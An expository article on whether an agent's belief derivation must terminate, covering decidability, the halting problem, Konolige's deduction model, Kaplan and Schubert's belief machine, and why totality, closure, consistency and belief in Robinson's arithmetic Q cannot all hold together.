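# Must an agent's belief derivation always terminate? Decidable and semidecidable models of belief

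## What does it mean for belief derivation to terminate?

In logic and artificial intelligence, a model of belief is a formal account of which sentences an agent believes. The agent may be a person, a program or an idealised reasoner. Nobody stores every sentence they believe, so many models give the agent a stock of stored sentences, called base beliefs, and a way of deriving more. Belief derivation starts from the base beliefs and works out whether the agent believes a given sentence, called the query. The agent's belief set contains every sentence it counts as believing. This design comes partly from engineering practice. According to the survey entry *Konolige* (1994), the AI researcher Kurt Konolige observed that a typical knowledge-based system had a database of symbolic "beliefs" and an inference mechanism that could miss some of what followed from them.

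Suppose an agent has two base beliefs, "Fido is a terrier" and "Rex is a poodle", and one rule, which derives "x is a dog" from "x is a terrier". If we ask whether the agent believes "Fido is a terrier", the answer is yes because that is a base belief. For "Fido is a dog", the answer is yes after one use of the rule. The rule can then produce nothing more, so the belief set has three members. "Rex is a dog" is not one of them, so the answer for that sentence is no. The agent does not believe that Rex is a dog, but it does not believe that Rex is not a dog either.

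Suppose a second rule derives "the mother of x is a terrier" from "x is a terrier". The belief set is now infinite, since Fido's mother, her mother and so on are all terriers and all dogs. A process that generates consequences one after another, and compares each with the query, will soon find "Fido's mother is a dog", but it will run forever on "Rex is a dog". A better process would inspect the query first. Every derivable sentence about dogs concerns Fido or one of his maternal ancestors, so this process could immediately answer no for Rex. The first process's failure to terminate therefore doesn't show that every process using the same beliefs would fail to terminate.

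### Total procedures, decidable sets and semidecidable sets

A procedure, or algorithm, is a finite recipe, fixed in advance, that someone could follow mechanically without judgement or outside information. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets aside practical limits of time and memory, as do the definitions below, so "finite time" may mean a billion years. A procedure is total if it returns an answer for every input. A procedure that runs forever on some inputs computes only a partial function, which has no value for those inputs.

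A set is decidable if some procedure always halts and correctly answers whether something is a member. It is semidecidable if some procedure halts and answers yes on exactly the members, though it may run forever on non-members. It is co-semidecidable if its complement is semidecidable, which means some procedure can confirm every non-member but may run forever on members. These definitions usually concern sets of natural numbers, but they also apply to sets of sentences because each sentence can be given a code number from which it can be recovered.

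Semidecidable sets are also called "computably enumerable" because they are exactly the sets whose members some procedure can list. Given such a list, one can confirm a member by waiting for it to appear. To make a list from a procedure that confirms members, one can't simply test candidates one at a time, because the procedure might run forever on a non-member and never reach the next candidate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Computability Theory*, a set of lecture notes, avoids this by dovetailing, which means running one step on the first candidate, then another step on the first and one on the second, and so on, adding new candidates while continuing to run the old ones. Every member then reaches the list after a finite time.

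Whether a set is decidable does not depend on what anyone knows about it. The MIT notes give the example of the set of numbers n for which the decimal expansion of pi contains n or more 7s in a row. Either every number is in this set or there is a largest one, and in both cases a very simple procedure decides it, but nobody knows which procedure is the right one. The agent with the endless line of terriers is in a related position if it uses the naive process, because its belief set is decidable but its derivation process is not total. Requiring a total process is therefore stronger than requiring a decidable belief set, since the agent must actually run a procedure that halts on every query.

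### The halting problem

Some sets are semidecidable but not decidable. The standard example comes from the halting problem, which is to determine, for any procedure and input, whether the procedure eventually stops on that input. Each procedure has a finite written description, so we can list them all in a fixed order as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Suppose a total procedure H solved the halting problem. We could then use H to build a new procedure D, which works as follows on an input n.

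1. Use H to check whether Aₙ halts on input n.
2. If it does not, return 0.
3. If it does, run Aₙ on n and return its output plus 1.

D halts on every input. Since D is a procedure, it is in the list, say as Aⱼ. On input j, D returns one more than Aⱼ returns on j. But Aⱼ is D, so D's output on j would have to be one greater than itself. This is impossible, so H cannot exist. If a procedure does halt, we can still confirm this in principle by running it until it stops.

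The result applies to belief once an agent's rules can trace a computation. Suppose an agent has no base beliefs and three rules. The first lets it write down the starting configuration of any program on any input. The second takes it from a configuration to the next one. The third lets it derive "this program halts on this input" from a configuration in which the program has stopped. Each application of a rule is a computation that always finishes, but the agent's belief set is only semidecidable, because a procedure that correctly answered every query about it would solve the halting problem.

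### The alternation argument

If a set and its complement are both semidecidable, the set is decidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* credits this result to Emil Post (1944). To prove it, let P be a procedure that halts exactly on the members of a set S, and Q a procedure that halts exactly on the non-members. We can decide whether x is in S by alternating between P and Q on x, one step at a time. Since x is either in S or not, exactly one of the procedures eventually halts. The answer is yes if P halts and no if Q halts.

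The interleaving is essential because anyone who waits for P to finish before starting Q will wait forever whenever x is outside S. The converse of the theorem also holds, since a procedure that decides S can confirm both members and non-members.

The theorem also implies that the set of non-halting cases is not semidecidable, since the set of halting cases is semidecidable but not decidable. So no procedure can confirm every non-halting case without error. The same reasoning applies to any belief set that is semidecidable but undecidable. An observer who waits long enough can confirm any belief, but any correct method for confirming non-belief must miss some sentences the agent does not believe.

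### A reasoner that can always answer and one that cannot

Sentences in propositional logic are built from unanalysed basic statements using "and", "or", "not" and "if". Suppose an agent has finitely many base beliefs in this language and believes everything they entail. It can answer a query by writing out a truth table, with one row for each way of making the basic statements true or false. It then checks whether the query is true in every row where all the base beliefs are true. With n basic statements the table has 2ⁿ rows, so the process terminates on every query.

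This agent's belief set is nonetheless infinite. *Formalizing a Deductively Open Belief Space* points out that keeping only one sentence from each group of logical equivalents still leaves on the order of 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ sentences for n basic statements, or about four billion when n is five. The agent could never write out its full belief set, but with five basic statements it can answer any single query about it from a table of 32 rows. A total process can still be slow, since thirty basic statements require a table of about a billion rows.

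First-order logic adds names, predicates, relations and the quantifiers "all" and "some". A first-order sentence is valid if it is true under every interpretation of its vocabulary. Kurt Gödel proved that every valid sentence has a proof from a fixed system of axioms and rules. A program can check a proposed proof by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. It can also search for a proof by numbering the symbols of the language and, at stage n, generating every string of at most n symbols drawn from the first n. Each stage produces finitely many strings, and the program checks whether any of them is a proof of the target sentence. If the sentence is valid, the program eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, the search continues through longer strings forever, and the failure to find a proof by any given stage doesn't show that none exists.

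Even a cleverer search could not decide the validity of every first-order sentence. David Hilbert and his school hoped for a method that would, but in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that none exists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*. One way to see why is that first-order sentences can describe a machine's run step by step. For each program and input, we can construct a sentence that is valid exactly if the program halts, so a procedure that decided validity would solve the halting problem.

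The alternation argument fails here, even if we pair the search for a proof with a search for an interpretation that makes the sentence false, because some invalid sentences are false only in infinite interpretations. For example, consider the claims that nothing is less than itself, that "less than" is transitive, and that everything is less than something. The sentence denying that all three hold is true in every finite, non-empty domain, because a chain of ever greater things must eventually loop, but it is false among the natural numbers. A search for a proof of this sentence never succeeds, and neither does a search for a finite interpretation that makes it false. Searching for a proof of the negation does not always help either, because many sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof, just as the agent with the terrier believed neither that Rex was a dog nor that he was not.

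If a procedure can recognise an agent's base beliefs and check each use of a rule, the belief set is at least semidecidable, since one can search through the derivations. The belief set can still be undecidable, even if the base is finite. For example, a weak theory of arithmetic called Q has finitely many axioms but is undecidable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* notes. An agent that stored just those axioms and believed all their first-order consequences could not have a total derivation process.

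Propositional logic is decidable, and so is part of first-order logic. Leopold Löwenheim found a decision method for first-order sentences whose predicates apply to one thing at a time, such as "is a terrier" or "is a dog". An agent confined to such sentences can draw every consequence of a finite base and still answer every query. Once the language includes relations between things, such as "is a parent of", no decision method covers all of it.

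### Logical omniscience, implicit belief and explicit belief

An agent is logically omniscient if it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. The most common formal treatment of belief makes every agent logically omniscient. It uses possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, and an agent believes a sentence if it is true in every world compatible with the agent's beliefs. If "p" and "if p then q" are both true in all those worlds, so is "q", and the agent believes it too. The agent also believes every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, the main complaint against this approach is that it gives an "excessively idealized" picture.

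Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, support the complaint with two everyday questions. Most people who can say whether 12 is prime will claim to have known the answer for a long time, even if they had never considered it, but most people who can say whether 97 is prime have to work it out, and will say that they know it now. Both answers follow from the same elementary arithmetic but differ in the effort they take, and Kaplan and Schubert count as belief only what the agent can see to be true without conscious effort.

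The terms "implicit belief" and "explicit belief" come from Hector Levesque, who also devised a logic of explicit belief. Implicit belief covers whatever follows from what an agent believes, while explicit belief covers what the agent actively holds to be true. Explicit beliefs in this sense can include more than the base beliefs. Someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog, and Kaplan and Schubert fault many logics of explicit belief for failing to predict this. Work on belief change sometimes draws the line elsewhere. *Deductive belief change* describes implicit beliefs as those "merely derived" from explicit ones. On that usage, the belief that Fido is a dog could count as implicit, even though the agent reaches it in one step.

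Whether an agent is omniscient does not determine whether its derivations always terminate. An omniscient first-order agent with no base beliefs would believe exactly the valid sentences, so it could not have a total derivation process. But the propositional agent with its truth table is omniscient within its own language and always answers. The program-tracing agent is so far from omniscient that it does not even believe that if Fido is a dog then Fido is a dog, yet its belief set is still undecidable. Giving an agent weaker rules than full logic therefore does not guarantee that its derivations will end.

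A modeller therefore has to choose whether to require termination. Konolige assumed a total derivation process, and Kaplan and Schubert likewise require an answer to every query in finite time. The alternative is to allow derivation to run forever, and to count as believed any sentence it would reach after a finite number of steps. Both approaches eventually return a yes for every sentence the agent believes, but only the first must also return a no for every sentence the agent does not believe.

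## Why have models of belief required an answer in finite time?

Konolige required belief derivation to terminate because he wanted a model of the part of a robot that answers questions for its planner. Kaplan and Schubert also required termination, appealing to what people ordinarily mean by "believe". Konolige later left the requirement out.

### Konolige's belief subsystem

Konolige based the model in *A Deductive Model of Belief* (1983) on the robot planning programs of the time. One of them, STRIPS, searched for sequences of actions that would achieve a goal, and it needed facts about the world to predict what each action would do. Konolige treated the part of such a program that holds and derives these facts as a separate component, the belief subsystem. He described it more fully in *Belief and Incompleteness* (1984), reprinted in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*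 (Moore, Croft et al., 1985).

The subsystem contains base beliefs, inference rules and a control strategy, which determines which rules to apply and when to abandon a line of inference. The planner can ask the subsystem to add or delete a base belief, or query whether it believes a sentence. To answer a query, the control strategy tries to derive the sentence from the base beliefs. Konolige modelled only how the subsystem answers queries, not how it revises beliefs.

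A planner must be able to determine when it does not know something, as well as when it does. Moore and colleagues discuss someone who wants to telephone Smith. The caller must be able to dial and must know Smith's number, but a caller who does not know the number can plan to look it up. To make that plan, the caller must first realize that they do not know the number. A robot that searched its beliefs for the number forever would never dial it or look it up.

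Konolige represented the subsystem by a deduction structure, which is a pair (B, R) of base beliefs B and rules R. The belief set contains every sentence that the rules in R can derive from B. Each rule must meet three conditions:

- It is computable, so a procedure can carry out any single use of it.
- It takes a fixed, finite number of premises.
- It is sound, which means that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

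The second condition rules out inferring "everything is F" from infinitely many sentences, one for each thing. Kaplan and Schubert think Konolige's main purpose was to exclude default rules, such as "conclude that a bird can fly unless you believe otherwise", which depend on all the agent's beliefs. Without such rules, adding a base belief never removes a derived one, so an observer who knows only some of the agent's beliefs can infer others without worrying that the unknown ones will cancel them. Soundness matters less, and Konolige noted that none of his major technical results depended on it.

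### Totality and closure

In 1983 Konolige assumed that belief derivation is total, meaning that every query gets an answer in finite time, and that it satisfies closure, meaning that an agent already believes whatever its rules can derive from its beliefs. He inferred that, for every set of base beliefs, the set of sentences the rules can derive must be decidable.

The inference works because closure makes believing a sentence the same as being able to derive it. Answering a query about a sentence p then means determining whether R derives p from B, so a process that answers every query also decides what is derivable. Without closure the inference would fail. For example, an agent with a complete set of first-order rules could give up on any query after a thousand steps and answer no. It would answer every query, but it would say no to many sentences that its rules could derive, and what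 its rules can derive would remain undecidable. The conclusion must also be restricted to bases that an agent could store, because an infinite base can be undecidable even if the agent has no rules.

Konolige assumed closure mainly to simplify the observer's task. To describe a complicated control strategy, an observer would need axioms about its agendas and proof trees, and would have to simulate its inferences one by one. Closure lets the observer ignore where a belief came from, since anything the rules derive from the agent's beliefs is also a belief. It doesn't make the agent logically omniscient, because the rules may be too weak to derive every logical consequence.

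### Why a time limit would not do

The easiest way to guarantee an answer is to stop the search after a fixed amount of work and return "no". Konolige excluded control strategies that limit effort globally in this way. A global limit caps the total work across all lines of inference, whereas a local limit stops each line at a certain point regardless of the work done on the others.

Suppose an agent has the base belief "Fido is a terrier" and three rules, which lead from "terrier" to "dog", from "dog" to "mammal" and from "mammal" to "animal". It can apply rules only twice per query. The agent believes that Fido is a dog and a mammal, but not that he is an animal, because that would take a third step. Its belief set is therefore not closed under its rules, since "Fido is an animal" follows in a single step from its belief that Fido is a mammal.

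Now suppose the agent also learns that Rex is a terrier, and its control strategy always starts with the newest base belief. It spends both steps on Rex and no longer believes that Fido is a mammal. No deduction structure can behave this way, because in a deduction structure a new base belief never removes a derived one. In *Belief and Incompleteness*, Konolige accepted that deduction structures only approximate agents with global limits. An observer of such an agent would have to distinguish its base beliefs from beliefs that took some effort to infer, so a single notion of belief would not be enough.

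With a local limit of two steps per line, the news about Rex would not affect what the agent believes about Fido. But the agent would still believe that Fido is a mammal without believing that he is an animal, so closure would still fail. Konolige argued that for any strategy with a local limit, exhaustive use of some other set of rules would produce the same beliefs. This replacement works only if the sentences themselves record how much work went into them, as in his chess example, where each sentence about a position's value includes the depth of the search behind it.

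Without global limits, Konolige therefore lacked the simplest guarantee of termination. If closure holds and every query gets an answer, the rules themselves must guarantee termination.

### How totality dropped out of the model

By 1984 Konolige no longer listed totality among the properties of his model. *Belief and Incompleteness* gives four properties of a deduction structure. The structure's language must have well-defined truth conditions, its rules must meet the three conditions above, its belief set must be closed, and its sentences about belief must refer to the belief set of another deduction structure. The requirement that rules be computable applies only to a single use of a rule, so the program-tracing agent described earlier meets it even though the agent's belief set is undecidable.

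Konolige also required the derivation process to use computable, sound rules with a bounded number of premises, to be closed, and to count every base belief as a belief. None of these conditions ensures that a query ends. He explicitly allowed agents he called "saturated", whose rules are complete for their language. If that language includes all of first-order logic, the undecidability result of Church and Turing means that no process can answer every query about such an agent's beliefs. So Konolige dropped the requirement that every query end, but gave no argument against it.

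The change makes no difference to Konolige's main example, a variation on the three wise men puzzle. A king paints a white dot on each man's forehead, tells them that there is at least one white dot, and asks each for the colour of his own. Konolige gave the men complete first-order rules, but the puzzle's language has only three basic statements, one for each dot. To show that none of the men could initially work out his own colour, Konolige used a stronger logic with a known decision procedure. If that logic could not derive the colour, neither could the men. This method might not be available in a richer language. One rule in Konolige's logic lets the observer conclude that an agent cannot derive a sentence, but only after showing that no derivation exists. If the agent's rules are undecidable, no procedure can show this in every case where it is true.

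Konolige was still concerned about agents that never reach a negative conclusion. He imagined a wise man who cannot see his own spot and keeps thinking of new ways he might learn its colour. There might be a mirror, and when there isn't, his brother might have written the colour on a slip of paper, and so on. Konolige's remedy was to specify which beliefs bear on the question. This stops the man from considering endless new possibilities, but it does not ensure that his derivations end, since even a finite set of base beliefs, like the axioms of Q, can have an undecidable set of consequences.

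Konolige's thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984), still presented the model as a way to take account of an agent's limited resources. He developed the thesis into a book in 1986, which Kaplan and Schubert read as allowing uncomputable belief sets. According to them, the book requires each rule to be computable and to have a fixed number of premises, but a complete set of first-order rules can satisfy both requirements.

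Later work on the same approach returned to decidable systems. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* follows Konolige's book in modelling an agent's explicit knowledge with deduction rules, but concentrates on systems in which a procedure can decide whether the rules derive a given fact from a finite set of others. In one example, an eavesdropper intercepts messages and can encrypt or join together any that he has. With one message and one key, he can construct infinitely many new messages by encrypting the result repeatedly. We can still decide whether he can construct a particular message, because we can take it apart layer by layer and check whether he has the pieces.

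### The belief machine

Kaplan and Schubert made termination part of the definition of a believer. A belief machine has a set of possible states, an initial state S₀, and two functions:

- ASK(S, φ) returns yes or no, according to whether a machine in state S believes the sentence φ.
- TELL(S, φ) returns the state that the machine enters when it receives φ in state S.

Kaplan and Schubert require both functions to be recursive, which here means that a procedure that halts on every input computes each one. In every state, the belief set contains exactly the sentences for which ASK returns yes, so it is decidable.

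The definition does not mention rules or derivations. A machine can store its information as sentences, maps or graphs, as long as it answers queries that come as sentences. TELL can also reject a new sentence, or remove old beliefs to accommodate it. In Konolige's model, by contrast, an agent that learns something inconsistent with its beliefs comes to believe a contradiction.

A belief machine can use the kind of time limit that Konolige excluded. Its ASK function can search for a first-order proof for a thousand steps and then return no if it hasn't found one, because such a function is recursive. But when one agent simulates another's machine to predict its beliefs, Kaplan and Schubert require that telling the machine something it already believes leave its belief set unchanged. The agent limited to two steps doesn't meet this requirement. It already believes that Fido is a mammal, but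 if someone told it so, it would store the sentence and have enough steps left to derive a new belief, that he is an animal.

### A machine that stores clauses

Kaplan and Schubert describe a simple belief machine that stores a list of clauses in the order it learned them. A clause consists of basic statements or their negations, joined by "or". For example, "Every terrier is a dog" becomes "x is not a terrier or x is a dog". One clause subsumes another if, after suitable replacements for its variables, each of its parts appears in the other. The clause about terriers subsumes "Fido is not a terrier or Fido is a dog", and "Rex is a poodle" subsumes "Fido is a terrier or Rex is a poodle". A clause entails every clause it subsumes.

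ASK answers a query by converting the sentence into one or more clauses and returning yes if each is subsumed by some stored clause. TELL rejects any sentence that says that something exists without naming it. For any other sentence, TELL first runs ASK on the sentence and does nothing if the answer is yes. Otherwise, it runs ASK on the negation. If that answer is no, TELL adds the sentence to the list. If it is yes, the sentence contradicts what the machine believes, so TELL removes enough clauses to stop the machine believing the negation and then adds the sentence.

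The table follows a machine that starts with an empty list and receives six sentences.

| Sentence told | ASK the sentence | ASK its negation | What TELL does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every terrier is a dog | no | no | adds it |
| Fido is a terrier | no | no | adds it |
| Rex is a poodle | no | no | adds it |
| Fido is a terrier or Rex is a poodle | yes | not needed | changes nothing |
| Some dog is a mongrel | not needed | not needed | rejects it |
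| Fido is not a terrier or Rex is not a poodle | no | yes | removes "Fido is a terrier" and adds the new sentence |

The negation of the last sentence is "Fido is a terrier and Rex is a poodle". The machine believes both halves and must give one up. For each half, it finds the most recently learned clause that subsumes it, then gives up the half whose clause is older. It learned about Fido before Rex, so it stops believing that Fido is a terrier.

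After the first three sentences, the machine does not believe that Fido is a dog. That conclusion requires combining two stored clauses, but ASK compares each clause of the query with only one stored clause at a time. As the previous section noted, Kaplan and Schubert criticised many logics of explicit belief for failing to predict this inference. They use the machine only to illustrate their formal conditions, but it shows that a total process can miss obvious beliefs.

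The machine always halts, because after finitely many inputs it has stored finitely many clauses, and each can be matched with a clause of the query in only finitely many ways. It can still be very slow. Converting the query "a₁ and b₁, or a₂ and b₂, ..., or aₙ and bₙ", where all the basic statements are different, produces 2ⁿ clauses, since each clause takes one statement from every pair. If the machine stores a₁ and b₁, each clause is subsumed by one or the other, so the answer is yes. But with forty pairs, ASK would have to check about a trillion clauses before answering.

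### An answer in finite time or a quick answer

Kaplan and Schubert require ASK to be recursive because they think an uncomputable belief set conflicts with our intuitions about belief. Their main evidence is the contrast between people's answers about whether 12 is prime and whether 97 is. They also say that most people who correctly answer whether Copenhagen is north of Rome will claim to have known it for a long time, but few would claim this about whether the full names of Lincoln's and Kennedy's assassins have equal lengths. The longer people take to answer, the less likely they are to claim that they knew all along.

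These examples concern effort, and every question in them can be settled in finite time. To check that 97 is prime, it is enough to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, since any composite number below 100 has a prime factor below 10. The same method eventually gives an answer for every whole number. A belief machine whose ASK function used this method would be recursive, and it would count as believing that 97 is prime, along with every truth about which hundred-digit numbers are prime. Kaplan and Schubert's definition therefore allows beliefs that their own account of the word "believes" excludes.

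Kaplan and Schubert's belief machine covers only what an agent infers automatically, and the agent may also reason in other ways, such as by reflection. Someone who works out that 97 is prime can then TELL the machine, which enters a new state that includes this belief. The formal definition does not limit how much of this reasoning ASK can do by itself, so the modeller has to decide where automatic inference ends.

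If ordinary usage requires quick answers, it also supports termination. Suppose we can calculate, for each sentence, the maximum number of steps an agent can take to derive it and still count as having already believed it. We could run the derivation for that many steps and, if it hasn't produced a yes, conclude that the agent doesn't believe the sentence. This procedure always halts, so the belief set is decidable. Ordinary usage doesn't supply an exact number of steps, but the argument works with any number. However, limiting the search can make the agent's beliefs lose closure, as happened with the agent that could take only two steps.

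This argument gives the modeller a way to decide what the agent believes, but it doesn't show that the agent itself must be able to answer no. Someone can fail to believe a sentence, in Kaplan and Schubert's effortless sense, without being able to tell that they don't believe it.

A planner has a better reason to need a negative answer, but it also needs the answer soon. Konolige imagined two chess programs that assume every agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs. They conclude that they must already know whether White can force a win, and that there is no reason to play. Chess is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or pawn advance, so an exhaustive search would eventually determine whether White can force a win. But a total derivation process that carried out the whole search would not help either program, because no foreseeable computer could finish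 it.

A planner could also enforce its own deadline. If the belief subsystem has not returned an answer in time, the planner can act as though the answer were no, even if the subsystem might run forever. Under the model, the agent may then count as believing a sentence, because its rules would eventually derive it, even though the agent acts as if it had no such belief.

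## What must an agent give up if it always answers?

A belief machine answers every query, and a saturated deduction structure believes everything that follows from its base beliefs in first-order logic. An agent that knows a little arithmetic cannot do both without contradicting itself. More exactly, no agent can have all four of these properties:

- It is total, so it answers yes or no to every query in finite time and believes exactly the sentences that get a yes.
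- Its beliefs are closed under first-order consequence, so it believes everything that follows from them.
- It is consistent, so it never believes both a sentence and its negation.
- It believes the axioms of Q, the weak theory of arithmetic.

### Robinson's Q

Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson introduced Q to study undecidability. Its language has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and "the next number", which Cheng (2019), in *Finding the limit of incompleteness I*, writes as S. The numeral for 2 is therefore SS0. Q has seven axioms:

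1. If Sx = Sy, then x = y.
2. Sx is never 0.
3. Every number other than 0 is Sy for some y.
4. x + 0 = x.
5. x + Sy = S(x + y).
6. x · 0 = 0.
7. x · Sy = (x · y) + x.

These axioms are enough to calculate with particular numbers. For example, 2 + 1 is SS0 + S0, which equals S(SS0 + 0) by axiom 5, and this equals SSS0, or 3, by axiom 4. But the axioms imply few general laws. Cheng points out that they do not even imply that addition is associative, although they imply every instance of this law with particular numbers.

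We can also use Q to trace computations. A program that halts leaves a finite record of its steps, which we can code as a number. Checking whether a given number codes a correct record takes only a finite calculation, which the axioms support. So if a program halts, Q implies that it halts. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) gives the general principle that Q implies every true sentence asserting that some number passes a finite check of this kind.

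Let P be any program that answers yes or no whenever it halts. Let A(P, n) be the sentence "Some number encodes a run of P that answers yes on input n, and no smaller number encodes a run of P that answers no on n."

- If P answers yes on n, then A(P, n) follows from Q.
- If P answers no on n, then the negation of A(P, n) follows from Q.
- If P runs forever on n, then A(P, n) is false, but its negation may not follow from Q.

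Suppose P answers no, and let r be the number that records this answer. Using Q, we can check each number up to r and find that none records a yes. No number greater than r fits the description either, because r is smaller and records a no, so the negation follows. The logician J. Barkley Rosser used a similar device in 1936.

### Why the four properties conflict

Q is undecidable, and so is the set of valid first-order sentences, but an agent can sometimes make its beliefs decidable by learning more. For example, an omniscient first-order agent with no base beliefs cannot be total. If it learns that exactly one thing exists, however, it can answer any query by checking the finitely many ways that thing could be, such as a terrier or not a terrier.

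Q, however, is essentially undecidable, meaning that every consistent theory that extends it is also undecidable. The following proof adapts the one in the Open Logic Project's *Consistent Extensions of Q are Undecidable*.

Suppose an agent has all four properties. Let F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on be a list of all the arithmetical formulas with one blank for a number, and let Fₙ(n) be the sentence formed by filling the blank in Fₙ with the numeral for n.

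1. Write a program P that takes a number n, asks the agent whether it believes Fₙ(n), and returns the opposite answer. Because the agent is total, P always halts.
2. With n left blank, A(P, n) is itself a formula with one blank. It is therefore in the list, say as Fₖ, so that Fₖ(k) is the sentence A(P, k).
3. Ask the agent whether it believes Fₖ(k).

If the agent says yes, then P outputs no on k, so the negation of Fₖ(k) follows from Q. The agent believes Q and everything that follows from it, so it believes both Fₖ(k) and its negation and is inconsistent. If the agent says no, then P outputs yes on k, so Fₖ(k) follows from Q. The agent therefore believes Fₖ(k) and should have said yes. Neither answer is possible, so no such agent exists.

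### Giving up one of the four

An agent that is not total can keep the other three properties by believing exactly what follows from Q. If asked whether addition is associative, it will search for a proof forever. Teaching the agent more arithmetic would not solve the problem, because every consistent extension of Q is undecidable too.

Giving up consistency makes the agent useless. In first-order logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent agent with closed beliefs believes every sentence. Its derivation process is total because it can return yes to every query.

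An agent that does not believe Q can have the other three properties, and it may need to drop only one axiom. Cheng reports a theorem of Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson that deleting any one axiom of Q leaves a theory that can be extended to one that is decidable and complete (it settles every sentence in the language). For example, without axiom 2, zero could be the only number and its own successor. The other six axioms are then all true, and an agent that believes this can settle any arithmetical query by a short calculation, but it also believes that 0 = 1. An agent that drops axiom 7 instead can have more sensible beliefs. It can treat every product as zero, which reduces each query to one about addition alone, and Mojżesz Presburger found a decision method for those in 1929.

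If a total, consistent agent can express arithmetic and believes every consequence of its beliefs, it must believe that at least one axiom of Q is false. Having no opinion about Q is not enough. To see why, let q be the conjunction of Q's seven axioms, and suppose the agent does not believe "not q". We could then build a second agent that believes a sentence exactly when the first agent believes "if q, then" that sentence. The second agent would be total, since it only has to pass on each query in this form. Its beliefs would be closed and would include Q. They would also be consistent, because otherwise the first agent would believe "not q". The second agent would therefore have all four properties, which is impossible.

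Using a different vocabulary does not help either, because any consistent theory into which we can translate Q is undecidable, as Cheng notes. This includes set theory, where sets can stand in for numbers. The conflict also does not depend on the general laws in Q. A weaker theory, R, replaces the general laws about addition and multiplication with facts about particular sums and products, and it is essentially undecidable too. *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) credits Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson with the proof.

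An agent whose beliefs are not closed can store the seven axioms, answer every query and stay consistent, for example by giving up each search after a thousand steps. But if all its beliefs follow from Q, the argument above shows that it misses the consequence Fₖ(k). It must say no to Fₖ(k), because a yes would mean that the negation followed from Q, and its no means that Fₖ(k) follows from Q. The obvious proof of Fₖ(k) traces the run of P, which contains the agent's entire thousand-step search, so the agent gives up before finding this proof. We could tell the agent that Fₖ(k) is true, but this would put it in a new state, and the same construction would then produce another consequence it misses.

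Konolige's 1983 model avoided the conflict because it required closure only under the agent's own rules.

### Why guessing does not help

Q implies neither that addition is associative nor that it isn't, so an agent could adopt either belief without contradicting the axioms. It might therefore seem that an agent could have an opinion on every arithmetical sentence if it stopped searching and guessed whenever Q leaves a sentence open.

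Some sets of opinions like this exist, such as the set of all sentences true of the natural numbers, but no total procedure can produce one. Suppose an agent accepts either each sentence or its negation, and no contradiction follows from what it accepts. Its beliefs are then closed, because if it rejected a consequence of them, it would accept the negation, and a contradiction would follow. An agent that guessed consistently while believing Q would therefore have all four properties.

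The task remains impossible even if the agent's guesses may contradict one another. Suppose the agent need only say yes to every sentence that follows from Q and no to every sentence whose negation follows from Q. It may give either answer to any other sentence, but it must answer. The Consistent Guessing Problem, described in *Archive for July, 2011* (Aaronson, 2011), helps show why no procedure can do this. The guesser receives a program and must say "accept" if the program accepts and "reject" if it rejects. If the program runs forever, either answer is allowed.

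Suppose a program G solved this problem. We could build a program R that takes a program M, runs G to get an answer for M on its own description, and returns the opposite. R always halts because G does. Now run R on its own description. Since R halts, G must give the same answer as R, but R returns the opposite of G's answer. This is a contradiction, so G cannot exist. But an agent that met our relaxed requirement would solve the problem, because we could ask it about A(P, n) for any program P and input n. If P accepts n, the sentence follows from Q and the agent says yes. If P rejects n, the negation follows and the agent says no.

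Aaronson notes that the logician Stephen Kleene had published essentially the same argument in 1967. *Gödel's Theorem Without Tears* (Kirst and Peters, 2023) gives a computer-checked version. It also shows that for any procedure that is right whenever the program accepts or rejects, one can construct a program on which the procedure runs forever.

Unlike Q, some essentially undecidable theories allow an agent that believes them to guess on the open sentences, provided that its guesses do not have to be consistent with one another. *Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) cites an example, due to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, for which some total procedure accepts everything the theory implies and rejects everything it refutes.

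Allowing derivation to run forever would not help an agent that must have an opinion on everything. If its belief set were semidecidable, it would also be decidable by the alternation argument, because a consistent agent of this kind rejects a sentence exactly when it believes the negation. Tossing coins would help only with some theories. Levin, in *Forbidden Information*, describes one that has no computable completion, but that a program can complete with 99% probability by choosing at random between pairs of axioms. He adds that this cannot work for Peano arithmetic, which extends Q with the principle of induction.

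Consistent guessing is nonetheless easier than deciding what follows from Q. With a way to decide that, we could solve the halting problem by checking whether "P halts" follows. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that no program is guaranteed to solve the halting problem with the help of whichever consistent guesser it is given. An agent that guesses consistently therefore has an easier task than one that works out what follows from its beliefs, but no program that always halts can guess consistently.

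### Testing the standard principles of belief

The usual modal logics of belief, which treat "the agent believes that" as an operator on sentences, obtain closure from two principles. Under rule N, agents believe every theorem of the logic. Under axiom K, an agent that believes φ and "if φ then ψ" also believes ψ. If ψ follows from several of an agent's beliefs, then "if the first, then if the second, and so on, then ψ" is a theorem. The agent believes this conditional by N, and it believes ψ by repeated use of K. So a consistent belief machine that obeys both principles cannot believe Q. Kaplan and Schubert ask what kind of machine would satisfy each principle separately.

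They find that a belief machine can obey N, for example by answering yes to everything, but that no machine that obeys N can "implement reasonable inference techniques". Their reason is that the theorems are undecidable, so a total machine that believes all of them must also believe some non-theorems.

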